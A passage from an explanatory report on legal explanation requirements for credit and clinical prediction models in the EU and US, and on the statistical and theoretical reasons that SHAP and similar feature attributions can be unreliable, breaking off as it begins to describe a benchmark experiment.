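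From 20 November 2026, under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, consumers whose creditworthiness is assessed automatically can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a person to review the decision. The AI Act of 2024 classes credit scoring as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Its Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it may add more for insurance customers than for borrowers.

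The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The Commission did not list Article 86 among the provisions to delay, but it did list the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends.

### What does a US bank have to show its supervisor?

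Banks call the work of developing, independently checking and monitoring their models "model risk management". From 2011, the main US guidance on it was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under SR 26-2, validators are supposed to judge a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense, and interpretability is one of several ways to do this. They might examine the underlying theory of some models, but the agencies think it may be more practical for others to use interpretability measures or compare the model with other models. A bank could therefore validate a credit model by comparing it with a simpler one, without ever computing a SHAP score. If it does compute one, the guidance provides no test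 of whether the score is right.

The agencies also describe "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's predictions with what later happened. This tests the predictions but not the reasons given for them. A model can predict default rates well across thousands of borrowers even if the reasons given for any one borrower's prediction are wrong.

The guidance is not binding. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning, such as the tree-based models common in credit, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves).

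Some definitions are also narrower. FinRegLab quotes the older guidance as defining model risk by its "adverse consequences", such as financial loss and legal liability. SR 26-2 refers to adverse *financial* consequences, so a wrong reason in a rejection letter is a model risk mainly if it costs the bank money. SR 26-2 also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It probably wouldn't cover a policy of rejecting everyone with a recent bankruptcy, yet Regulation B requires the lender to give that bankruptcy as a reason.

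None of this guidance is aimed at nonbank lenders, which FinRegLab observes may be more likely to use models with thousands of inputs. ECOA covers these lenders too, so the notice to applicants is the more important requirement for them.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also used its April bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to rescind its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

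On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its own examiners, covering AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other business. It calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order from September, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors banks could consider when rating the risk of a use, along with customer impact and whether a decision can be reversed. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, but the OCC warns that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome and that a bank's legal obligations stay the same.

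Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the OCC's guidance ignores the danger of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, one of the group's directors, asked how a bank can "claim its processes are credible" if it can't explain a denial. Another director, Phillip Basil, objected that the guidance omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk.

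Basil's objection seems overstated. Morrison Foerster's summary does mention boards and senior managers, but only as people who "may" assign responsibilities and set limits. The group has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already provides most of that guarantee. Audits would add more, because a lender can now send out thousands of reasons without anyone outside the company checking that they match the model.

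### What do other supervisors expect?

Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks and expressly covers AI. It directs institutions to manage each model in proportion to its risk and to consider explainability, among other things. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They suggest that a bank consider interpretability and explainability when judging an AI model's complexity, because more complex models need closer checking. A model that is hard to explain can still be approved under either set of rules.

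The International Association of Insurance Supervisors comes closer to the applicant's point of view in its July 2025 paper on supervising AI. It wants insurers to be able to tailor explanations of a system's results to the recipient, so a customer and a supervisor would receive different accounts of the same premium. The paper is guidance for supervisors and adds no binding requirements for insurers. An account written for a customer has to leave things out, and the paper doesn't specify how much an insurer can omit before the account stops being faithful to the model. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, has proposed conditions under which supervisors could accept models that nobody can fully explain.

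## What do health regulators and medical reporting standards ask for?

A rejected borrower in the United States gets a letter with reasons, but no US rule discussed below entitles a patient to the reasons for a risk score. Health regulators write more often about "transparency", which can mean disclosing how a model was built and tested, giving the reason for one patient's score, or making a claim about the causes of disease. For the pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, the developers could disclose which patients' records they used and how well the model predicted. They could also show a doctor that asthma took two points off one patient's score. The disclosure and the reason could both be accurate, but the claim that asthma protects people with pneumonia would still be false.

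### When can decision software avoid FDA review?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
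2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

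The fourth criterion concerns explanation but doesn't require companies to provide one. A company can sell software that no clinician can review, as long as it follows the rules for devices. Software that reads X-rays is a device however well it explains its results, because analysing images is enough to make it one.

The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended disclosing a plain-language summary of the algorithm's logic, data and validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient, such as missing measurements. In its summary of the FDA's policy, the Digital Medicine Society adds that software should highlight the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. Developers can also run usability tests to check that clinicians understand the basis for a recommendation, but a clear explanation could pass these tests even if it is wrong.

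The basis of some models is easier to review than that of others. If a heart-risk calculator adds up points for age, blood pressure and cholesterol and cites the study they came from, a doctor can redo the sum and read the study. If the calculator is instead a large collection of decision trees with 300 inputs, a SHAP plot might show that kidney function added three points to the patient's risk. The doctor can check the kidney result, but not whether three is the right share of the model's prediction or whether the model should use kidney function this way. The statute doesn't settle whether such a plot is enough.

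### How does the FDA treat risk scores and urgent alerts?

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January. None of these versions is binding. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that were arguably not in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the 6 January changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

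According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA's 2022 guidance classified a risk probability or score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, which failed the third criterion. This made many clinical prediction models devices, no matter how well their makers explained them.

The FDA has since relaxed this. Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the 6 January version, lists long-term risk calculators among the tools that can qualify for the exemption. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the FDA also plans not to enforce the device rules for some prediction software. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports the same for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment.

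The Digital Medicine Society explains that software for time-critical decisions is still usually a device because the user has no time to verify the recommendation. According to Docnotes, the exemption does not cover software that detects sepsis, stroke or abnormal heart rhythms from real-time data. By this reasoning, a sepsis alert such as Epic's would probably be a device.

The distinction makes sense for a nurse who has two minutes to respond to an alarm. But a doctor who has an afternoon to study a ten-year risk score may be no better able to tell whether the reasons given for it are right, and will wait years to see the outcome. The 2026 changes therefore rely more on clinicians' own review in cases where feedback is very slow.

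### Why is the US dropping its AI model cards?

Separate US rules cover disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified health record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Its HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive tools. The rule's broad definition, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. Developers didn't have to offer such tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether they were fair, valid and safe.

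From January 2025 this meant 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. They included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and its performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Users had to be able to see the information in plain language, on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The card described the tool as a whole, so it would have been the same for two patients who got the same score for quite different reasons.

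In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal (HTI-5) called for removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all model card requirements. The rule ONC finalised on 26 October 2026 removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the model card requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that it also dropped the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both requirements end on 28 December 2026.

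ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic accepts the point about clinicians. But a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the cards were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal.

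The commenters make a good point. A hospital that found a sepsis model performing badly on its own patients could compare the result with the performance stated on the card and complain to the supplier, even if nobody ever opened the card at the bedside. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in the purchase contract.

Software exempt from the FDA's device review under the Cures Act must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes a little too far when it also argues that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for the many tools outside that review. But the FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale, so it may never see whether a company has presented the basis for its recommendations well.

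Results still need to be checked even when a tool comes with a card and a reason for each score. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after human clinical review. So reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are known because the government kept records of the decisions and a campaign group sued to obtain them.

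### What does EU law require of clinical tools?

EU law has no exemption like the one in the Cures Act. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software for prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis, even if a clinician makes the final decision. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and its class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent body must assess software in class IIa or above before the manufacturer can sell it, although some older products have until the end of 2028 to comply.

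The manufacturer must show that the device performs as intended and state its purpose, performance and remaining risks in the instructions. The Regulation doesn't specifically require a reason for each patient's score. A manufacturer that advertised such reasons as a feature of the device would arguably need evidence for that claim, but the Regulation sets no test for such claims.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need an independent assessment. Under Article 13, a hospital must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output, so a system without such features is not automatically unlawful. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their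 own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and override it.

These duties depend on people being able to use the output sensibly, which a misleading SHAP plot would make harder. The Act requires the system's predictions to be accurate, but it doesn't specify how to measure an explanation's accuracy.

Most patients can't use the right to an explanation in Article 86, which also covers credit applicants. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. These include emergency patient triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

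Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission has proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it proposed a bigger change, moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements through the device rules.

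### What must a research paper report?

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. Authors should report where their data came from, how they built the model and how well it performed, in enough detail for others to use the model on new patients. The checklist has no separate item for SHAP or any other attribution method.

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) describes TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, a related tool for judging the risk of bias, as concerned mainly with complete methods and bias. It also says that items 12e and 14 of TRIPOD+AI require "transparent explanation", but item 12e is about measures of performance, as the paper explains in another passage, and item 14 is about fairness.

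In *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, Yang and Liu (2026) searched for studies published between January 2018 and November 2025. They conclude that tree-based models with SHAP dominate recent work on health records, but few studies formally evaluate the explanations. Many assessments check only whether the explanation looks plausible.

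This is only rough evidence of how common SHAP plots are. Yang and Liu give no percentage, and they searched for cancer papers that mentioned explainable AI. Their search can show which method is popular among researchers who explain their models, but not how many clinical prediction papers include an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues use a typical example of such a paper, a study of *E. coli* infection in 52,554 intensive care patients, 7.9% of whom were infected. The researchers compared eight models and chose one with an AUC of 0.745. They used SHAP to name gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium as key predictors, and put the model online as a risk calculator.

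The factors on that list are not necessarily causes. *E. coli* can itself cause sepsis, but doctors often give sedatives to the sickest patients, who are more prone to infection for other reasons. Cutting back on sedatives because of the plot might not prevent any infections. Zhang and colleagues warn that SHAP scores are not evidence of causal effects and may reflect confounding or faults in the data.

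### Does anyone have to prove that an attribution is reliable?

None of these laws, guidelines and checklists requires such proof, and none requires a claim about what causes a disease. They differ in the other information they require:

| | How the tool was built and tested | Reason for one patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Enough for a clinician to review the basis for a recommendation | The basis for the recommendation, with no set method |
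| US model cards, until 28 December 2026 | 31 attributes | Not required |
| EU device rules | Evidence for the assessor and instructions for users | Not specifically required |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and instructions | Output that users can interpret; a right to an explanation for listed uses such as emergency triage |
| TRIPOD+AI | Methods, performance and access to the model | Not required |

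Zhang and colleagues propose voluntary checks to fill the gap. Researchers would repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 random resamples of their patients, or with different random seeds. They would reject the model if its most influential inputs kept changing rank or direction, or if its main predictors had no plausible mechanism.

The second check could do harm, because a useful predictor doesn't have to be a cause. Sepsis may help a model recognise *E. coli* infection because the infection can lead to sepsis. The repeated analysis is more promising, but the proposal doesn't specify how much the ranks may change before a model fails.

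## Why does a weak signal make feature attributions unreliable?

SHAP scores come from a fitted model, which depends partly on which patients or borrowers happened to be in the sample. If researchers repeat a SHAP analysis on resampled patients, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the ranking of inputs will often change when the data are noisy. For a linear model, a short calculation shows how often the ranking will be wrong.

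### How does noise get into a SHAP value?

Take a linear model with independent inputs, in which each input $x_j$ has an estimated coefficient $\hat\beta_j$ and an average value $\mu_j$. Learning the value of input $j$ changes the expected prediction by the same amount whichever inputs came before it. Averaging over every order therefore makes no difference, and the SHAP value is

$$\hat\phi_j = \hat\beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j).$$

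*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for correlated inputs, provided that SHAP fills in missing values at random from the whole population. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that the version of SHAP that respects correlations gives this result only if the inputs are independent.

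The lender knows the borrower's debt and, almost exactly, the average debt. Nearly all the error in the score therefore comes from the coefficient, and standard regression theory gives its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j) = (x_j-\mu_j)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)\,(1-R_j^2)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ is the number of cases, and $R_j^2$ is the share of input $j$'s variation that the other inputs can predict. More noise or more correlation between inputs makes the score less precise. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, $R_j^2$ is 0.81 and the score's variance is 5.3 times what it would be without the correlation. This is because the regression can separate their effects only by using cases in which the two inputs differ, and there are few of those.

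The error matters most when it is large compared with the true coefficient. If input $j$ is the only one that affects the outcome, the squared standard error divided by the squared coefficient is $1/[n \cdot \mathrm{SNR} \cdot (1-R_j^2)]$. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore doubles this quantity, just as discarding half the data would. To get equally precise scores, an analyst needs 99 times as many cases when the highest achievable R² is 1% as when it is 50%.

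### How often does the wrong input come out on top?

Suppose a lender predicts the loss on a loan from the borrower's debt and spending, using 1,000 past loans. Both inputs are standardised to an average of zero and a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.9. Only debt affects the loss, but spending looks relevant because people who spend more tend to owe more.

The usual global attribution is the average absolute SHAP value. Since both inputs have the same spread, spending outranks debt whenever its estimated coefficient is larger in size. The true coefficients are $\beta$ for debt and zero for spending, so the true gap is $\beta$. The estimated gap varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

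$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-\rho)}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the inputs. With 1,000 loans and a correlation of 0.9, this is $0.141\sigma$.

If the highest achievable R² is 1%, $\beta$ is about $0.1\sigma$, so the true gap is 0.71 standard deviations. A normally distributed estimate falls at least that far below its average about 24% of the time, so the lender's SHAP chart would put spending above debt in roughly one sample in four. If the R² is 50%, $\beta$ equals $\sigma$ and the gap is 7.1 standard deviations, so this almost never happens.

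The table gives the chance that spending outranks debt for other values, including samples in which spending has a large negative coefficient:

| Highest achievable R² | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 5.9% | 24% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 16% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 50% | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Noise and correlation together make attributions far less reliable than either does alone. With an R² of 1% and a correlation of 0.9, debt gets a negative coefficient in about 8% of samples, and the chart would then show high debt reducing the loss.

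Real credit models are rarely this simple, but a similar rule seems to work for tree-based models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained such models with different random seeds and counted how often pairs of correlated inputs swapped ranks. They predicted this rate from the average gap between the two inputs' attributions, divided by how much that gap varied between models. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, which include the 0.71 above, the predicted and observed rates were both 23%. For smaller ratios, the formula predicted 40% but they observed 18%, so it can overestimate swaps when two inputs are nearly tied.

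### Why can't the lender just choose the better model?

Suppose the lender drops debt and predicts losses from spending alone. The R² of this model is the original 1% multiplied by the square of the 0.9 correlation between spending and debt, or 0.81%, so using the wrong input lowers R² by only 0.19 percentage points. In the 24% of samples where spending outranks debt, the spending-only model fits the sample better than a debt-only model does. The lender would need about 5,400 loans to reduce that share of samples to 5%. If the maximum R² were 50%, the spending-only model would reach 40.5%, and the lender would easily notice the difference.

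Models that predict about equally well on the same data form a Rashomon set. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, explain that noise makes these sets larger because it blurs the differences in accuracy that would otherwise rule models out. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model, which can be useful. But an explanation of one model describes only that model, and others in the set may rely on different features.

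Caraker and colleagues prove that when good models disagree about which input matters more, no single ranking can match all the models and also decide which input comes first. For example, one model may rely more on debt and another on spending. They propose averaging the scores of many models and reporting near-ties as ties.

Correlated inputs don't always swap places in the ranking, however. In Lending Club loan data, the same researchers found a correlation of 0.86 between a borrower's age and the length of their credit history, but the ranking stayed stable. Age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, a gap too large for retraining to reverse.

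### What if the model has learned noise?

The calculations so far used two inputs. Adding irrelevant ones makes it more likely that one of them will rank highly by chance. Suppose a regression on 1,000 cases has one real input, which can explain 1% of the variation, and 100 irrelevant ones, all independent of each other. The real input receives about 4% of the total attribution, and in about 40% of samples an irrelevant input ranks first. Removing duplicate inputs wouldn't help, because no two inputs are correlated.

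A flexible model can learn even more noise. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, to predict random numbers from 20 random inputs. The best possible model would have predicted the average every time, but XGBoost overfitted, and SHAP showed that it relied on several of the inputs. Permutation importance, computed on new data, showed that none of them improved the predictions.

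Both methods gave correct results. SHAP measured how the model used the inputs to make its predictions, and permutation importance measured whether using them made those predictions more accurate. An analyst who looked only at the SHAP chart might have concluded that the inputs helped predict the outcome.

Noise affects some predictions more than others. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when random inputs were added to real datasets, SHAP scores shifted towards those inputs mainly in cases where the model was less certain. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) reports that random inputs also distorted the ranking of the real ones in neural networks trained on biological data. The researchers suspect that the networks were finding accidental combinations of real and random inputs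 that reduced the training error.

LIME can add its own overfitting, because it fits a second model to the first model's predictions. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, gave neural networks clean images and film reviews, but gave LIME a noisy version of the features it used for its explanations. LIME still reproduced the networks' decisions almost perfectly, even when the features were very noisy. A close fit to the model's predictions is therefore poor evidence that the explanation makes sense. This test doesn't apply directly to a lender whose model and explanation use the same features.

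### Why do explanation methods ask about people who don't exist?

SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all change some inputs and leave others unchanged. If the inputs depend on each other, this creates unrealistic cases, such as a £200,000 loan with a monthly repayment of £50. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the artificial cases that SHAP creates for two correlated inputs, and many lie well outside the model's training data. The model still produces predictions for these cases, but there are no real outcomes to check them against.

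These answers can determine the explanation. Return to the population in which high debt and low income always occur together, with a predicted risk of 20% for that half and 10% for the other. An applicant with high debt is 5 points above the average, and how SHAP divides those points depends on what the model would predict for two kinds of people who never appear in the data:

| Prediction for high debt, high income | Prediction for low debt, low income | Debt's score | Income's score |
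|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| 15% | 15% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 0 | 5 |

The three models agree about every real person, so no test on real borrowers could tell them apart.

The version of SHAP that preserves correlations avoids this problem. But in the debt and spending example, it would give spending about 42% of the total attribution even with unlimited, normally distributed data, when the model no longer uses spending. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the dispute over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend random filling for almost every purpose, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer to preserve correlations in risk management, because unrealistic cases can produce implausibly large scores.

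In *Explainability in machine learning*, published in June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England showed how much correlation can matter. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fitted linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network, then applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one input. They compared each method's ranking of the top ten inputs with the true ranking and repeated the exercise 500 times.

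When the inputs were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated inputs, the typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. Agreement was negative in some runs. The correlations were generally modest, with a median size of about 0.2, although some pairs had much stronger ones.

Cickovic and Serafino attribute the drop to these methods' assumption that inputs are independent, but their design doesn't show how much of the drop comes from unrealistic cases. One of the four models was linear regression, where a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from its average, however correlated the inputs are. Any drop for that model would have to come mainly from errors in the coefficients. Cickovic and Serafino also compared the rankings with the process that generated the data rather than with what each model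 had learned, so the demonstration is good evidence that the rankings can be wrong about the world but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the models.

### Why do rare outcomes make things worse?

If 2% of borrowers defaulted, a lender with 10,000 past loans has only 200 defaults to learn from. In logistic regression with small effects, the variance of a coefficient depends on $n\,p(1-p)$ rather than on $n$ alone, where $p$ is the share of cases with the outcome. This quantity is 196 for the lender's loans, but it would be 2,500 if half the borrowers had defaulted.

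Suppose each standard deviation of debt raises the odds of default by 20%, while spending has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.9 with debt. In samples of 10,000 loans, spending would rank above debt in importance about 29% of the time if the default rate were 2%, compared with about 2% of the time if it were 50%. Some analysts copy the defaulters in their training data until there are as many of them as non-defaulters, but the copies add no information about which input matters.

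Hospitals have the same problem. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, a model trained on 10,000 patients has about 400 cases to learn from.

### What if the relationship changes?

More data reduces sampling error only if the relationship stays the same. Consider an investor with monthly data and a single input that explains 1% of the variation in returns. With five years of data, the estimated coefficient has the wrong sign in about 22% of samples. With fifty years, this falls to 0.7%, but few patterns in financial markets last that long once traders know about them. If the input predicted gains for the first half of the period and losses for the second, its average coefficient could be close to zero. SHAP would then show that the model hardly used the input, even though it had predicted returns throughout.

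SHAP doesn't use outcomes, so it also can't show the investor that an old pattern has stopped working. For a model trained last year, the same inputs and comparison group give the same SHAP scores, even if the relationship between those inputs and the outcome has since reversed.

Changes in the population can move the scores even when the model stays the same. Suppose an applicant owes £20,000 and the average debt is £12,000. If the lender updates its comparison group and the average rises to £18,000, the applicant's score for debt falls by three quarters. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proposes using shifts in attributions to monitor models after deployment. A lender can use such shifts as a warning that its applicants have changed, but it still needs repayment data to learn whether debt now has a different effect on default.

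### What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Two theoretical results show that attributions can mislead even when there is no sampling error and the software computes them exactly. Both concern what someone can learn about a model from its explanation.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients share. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. And if the model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score must depend only on its own effect. (Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the result as showing that these two properties can't coexist.)

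The problem appears even with a single input. Suppose a model's predicted default risk rises with debt up to £20,000 and falls after that. An applicant who owes £30,000 has a predicted risk of 12%, compared with an average of 8%, so debt receives a score of +4 percentage points. Paying off £5,000 would raise the predicted risk to 14%, although the applicant could reasonably take the positive score to mean that paying off some debt would lower it. The score compares the applicant's prediction with the average and doesn't show how the prediction would change if the debt changed slightly.

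Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any pattern of predictions near the applicant and any attribution score, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't reliably tell whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. Across all the models allowed, the guaranteed rates of correctly recognising each of these two patterns add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

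The proof assumes that the model could take a wide range of shapes, as neural networks can, and that the baseline includes cases some distance from the applicant. It doesn't apply to linear models, where a coefficient describes the effect everywhere. It also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is usually no better than random guessing. But the paper shows that the problem isn't limited to strange models. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the score was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. In the paper's experiments with small neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on most tasks, while simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

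Their alternative is to query the model directly. To find out whether a small change in debt would alter a prediction, an analyst can change the debt figure many times and record the results. For ten inputs and a model whose predictions can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the inputs that matter, with no false alarms. A bank can easily run that many queries on its own model, but an applicant usually can't.

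*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Suppose an applicant knows what kind of model the bank uses and has seen one prediction. Many models are consistent with that information. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it makes the set of possible models less complex, where complexity is measured by how well the models in the set could fit random labels.

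By this definition, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The latter can treat tiny groups of people separately, so the scores for one applicant put no useful limit on the predictions for others. Gradients are informative for linear models, but not for nearly linear models that may contain tiny, steep wiggles, because the slope at one point might reflect only a wiggle. An overfitted model can have this kind of irregularity, though the theorem doesn't involve noisy outcomes.

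Banks limit the depth of their trees, and the theorem for unlimited depth applies to them only if the applicant doesn't know the limit. But the positive result shows only that an explanation of a shallow tree narrows the possibilities by some amount, which could be very small. Applicants therefore need to know how simple or stable the model is before they can learn much from a single set of scores.

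### Is it enough that SHAP explains the model?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was designed only to explain models. If a model relies on spending, its SHAP values should show that, even if only debt causes losses. On this view, the 24% of wrong rankings are faults in the lender's model, not in the explanation.

Chen and colleagues defend a version of this position, arguing that the right kind of SHAP depends on its purpose. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict default, then replaced each applicant's inputs with the population average, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from the version that filled in missing inputs at random than with the ranking from the version that accounted for correlations, because the first picked out inputs the model used.

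For some purposes, such as a US adverse action notice, a lender needs only a faithful explanation of the model. A bank's validators may also want to know whether a model relies on a forbidden input, or on a column recorded after the borrower defaulted. In these cases, a faithful explanation of a bad model is useful because it helps people discover its flaws.

This defence is not enough if people use the scores to learn about borrowers, patients or markets. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. The share was 16.1% in leading journals. Some papers used SHAP to identify what customers wanted or why they were satisfied, and then recommended actions to managers. The defence applies to the method, but it can't support the papers' conclusions.

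Scientists often want to learn about the world, and for that purpose Chen and colleagues suggest the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. They simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This version found more of the 40 than random filling did, because it shared credit among genes that carried similar information. Sharing credit produces a better list of genes to test in a laboratory, but it doesn't prove that each gene on the list matters. A lender or doctor who wants a single reason for a single decision can't use such a list in the same way.

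The defence also doesn't cover every question about the model itself. An applicant may want to know what the model would predict if they earned more, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that a SHAP score can't generally answer this. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with counterfactual explanations in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. For example, a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account that she would get the loan with $14,000. She assumes that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she has saved the money and is 34. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false even though the bank's statement was true. The researchers propose that the bank also tell her how far each input can change before the advice no longer holds.

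## Do attributions find the right features when the right answer is known?

With real loans or patients, nobody knows for certain which inputs determine the outcome, so nobody can check whether an attribution is right. Researchers therefore generate artificial data from a formula they chose. In the experiments below, the better attribution methods usually found most of the right inputs, but they sometimes failed badly even when the model predicted well. Most of the experiments used outcomes far more predictable than stock returns.

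### Can attributions pick out a few real inputs from many irrelevant ones?

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, built *ChaosMining* to test this. In its main dataset, each case is a list of random numbers, and the first few determine the outcome through a known formula, such as the square of the first number. The default setting has 10,000 cases, 100 irrelevant inputs and label noise of 0.01.

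The researchers trained neural networks on four fifths of the cases and compared four attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, feature ablation and DeepLIFT. Feature ablation sets an input to zero and records how the prediction changes. DeepLIFT compares the prediction with a baseline and passes the difference back through the network layer by layer. A method scores 0.75 if four inputs really matter and three of them are among its top four.

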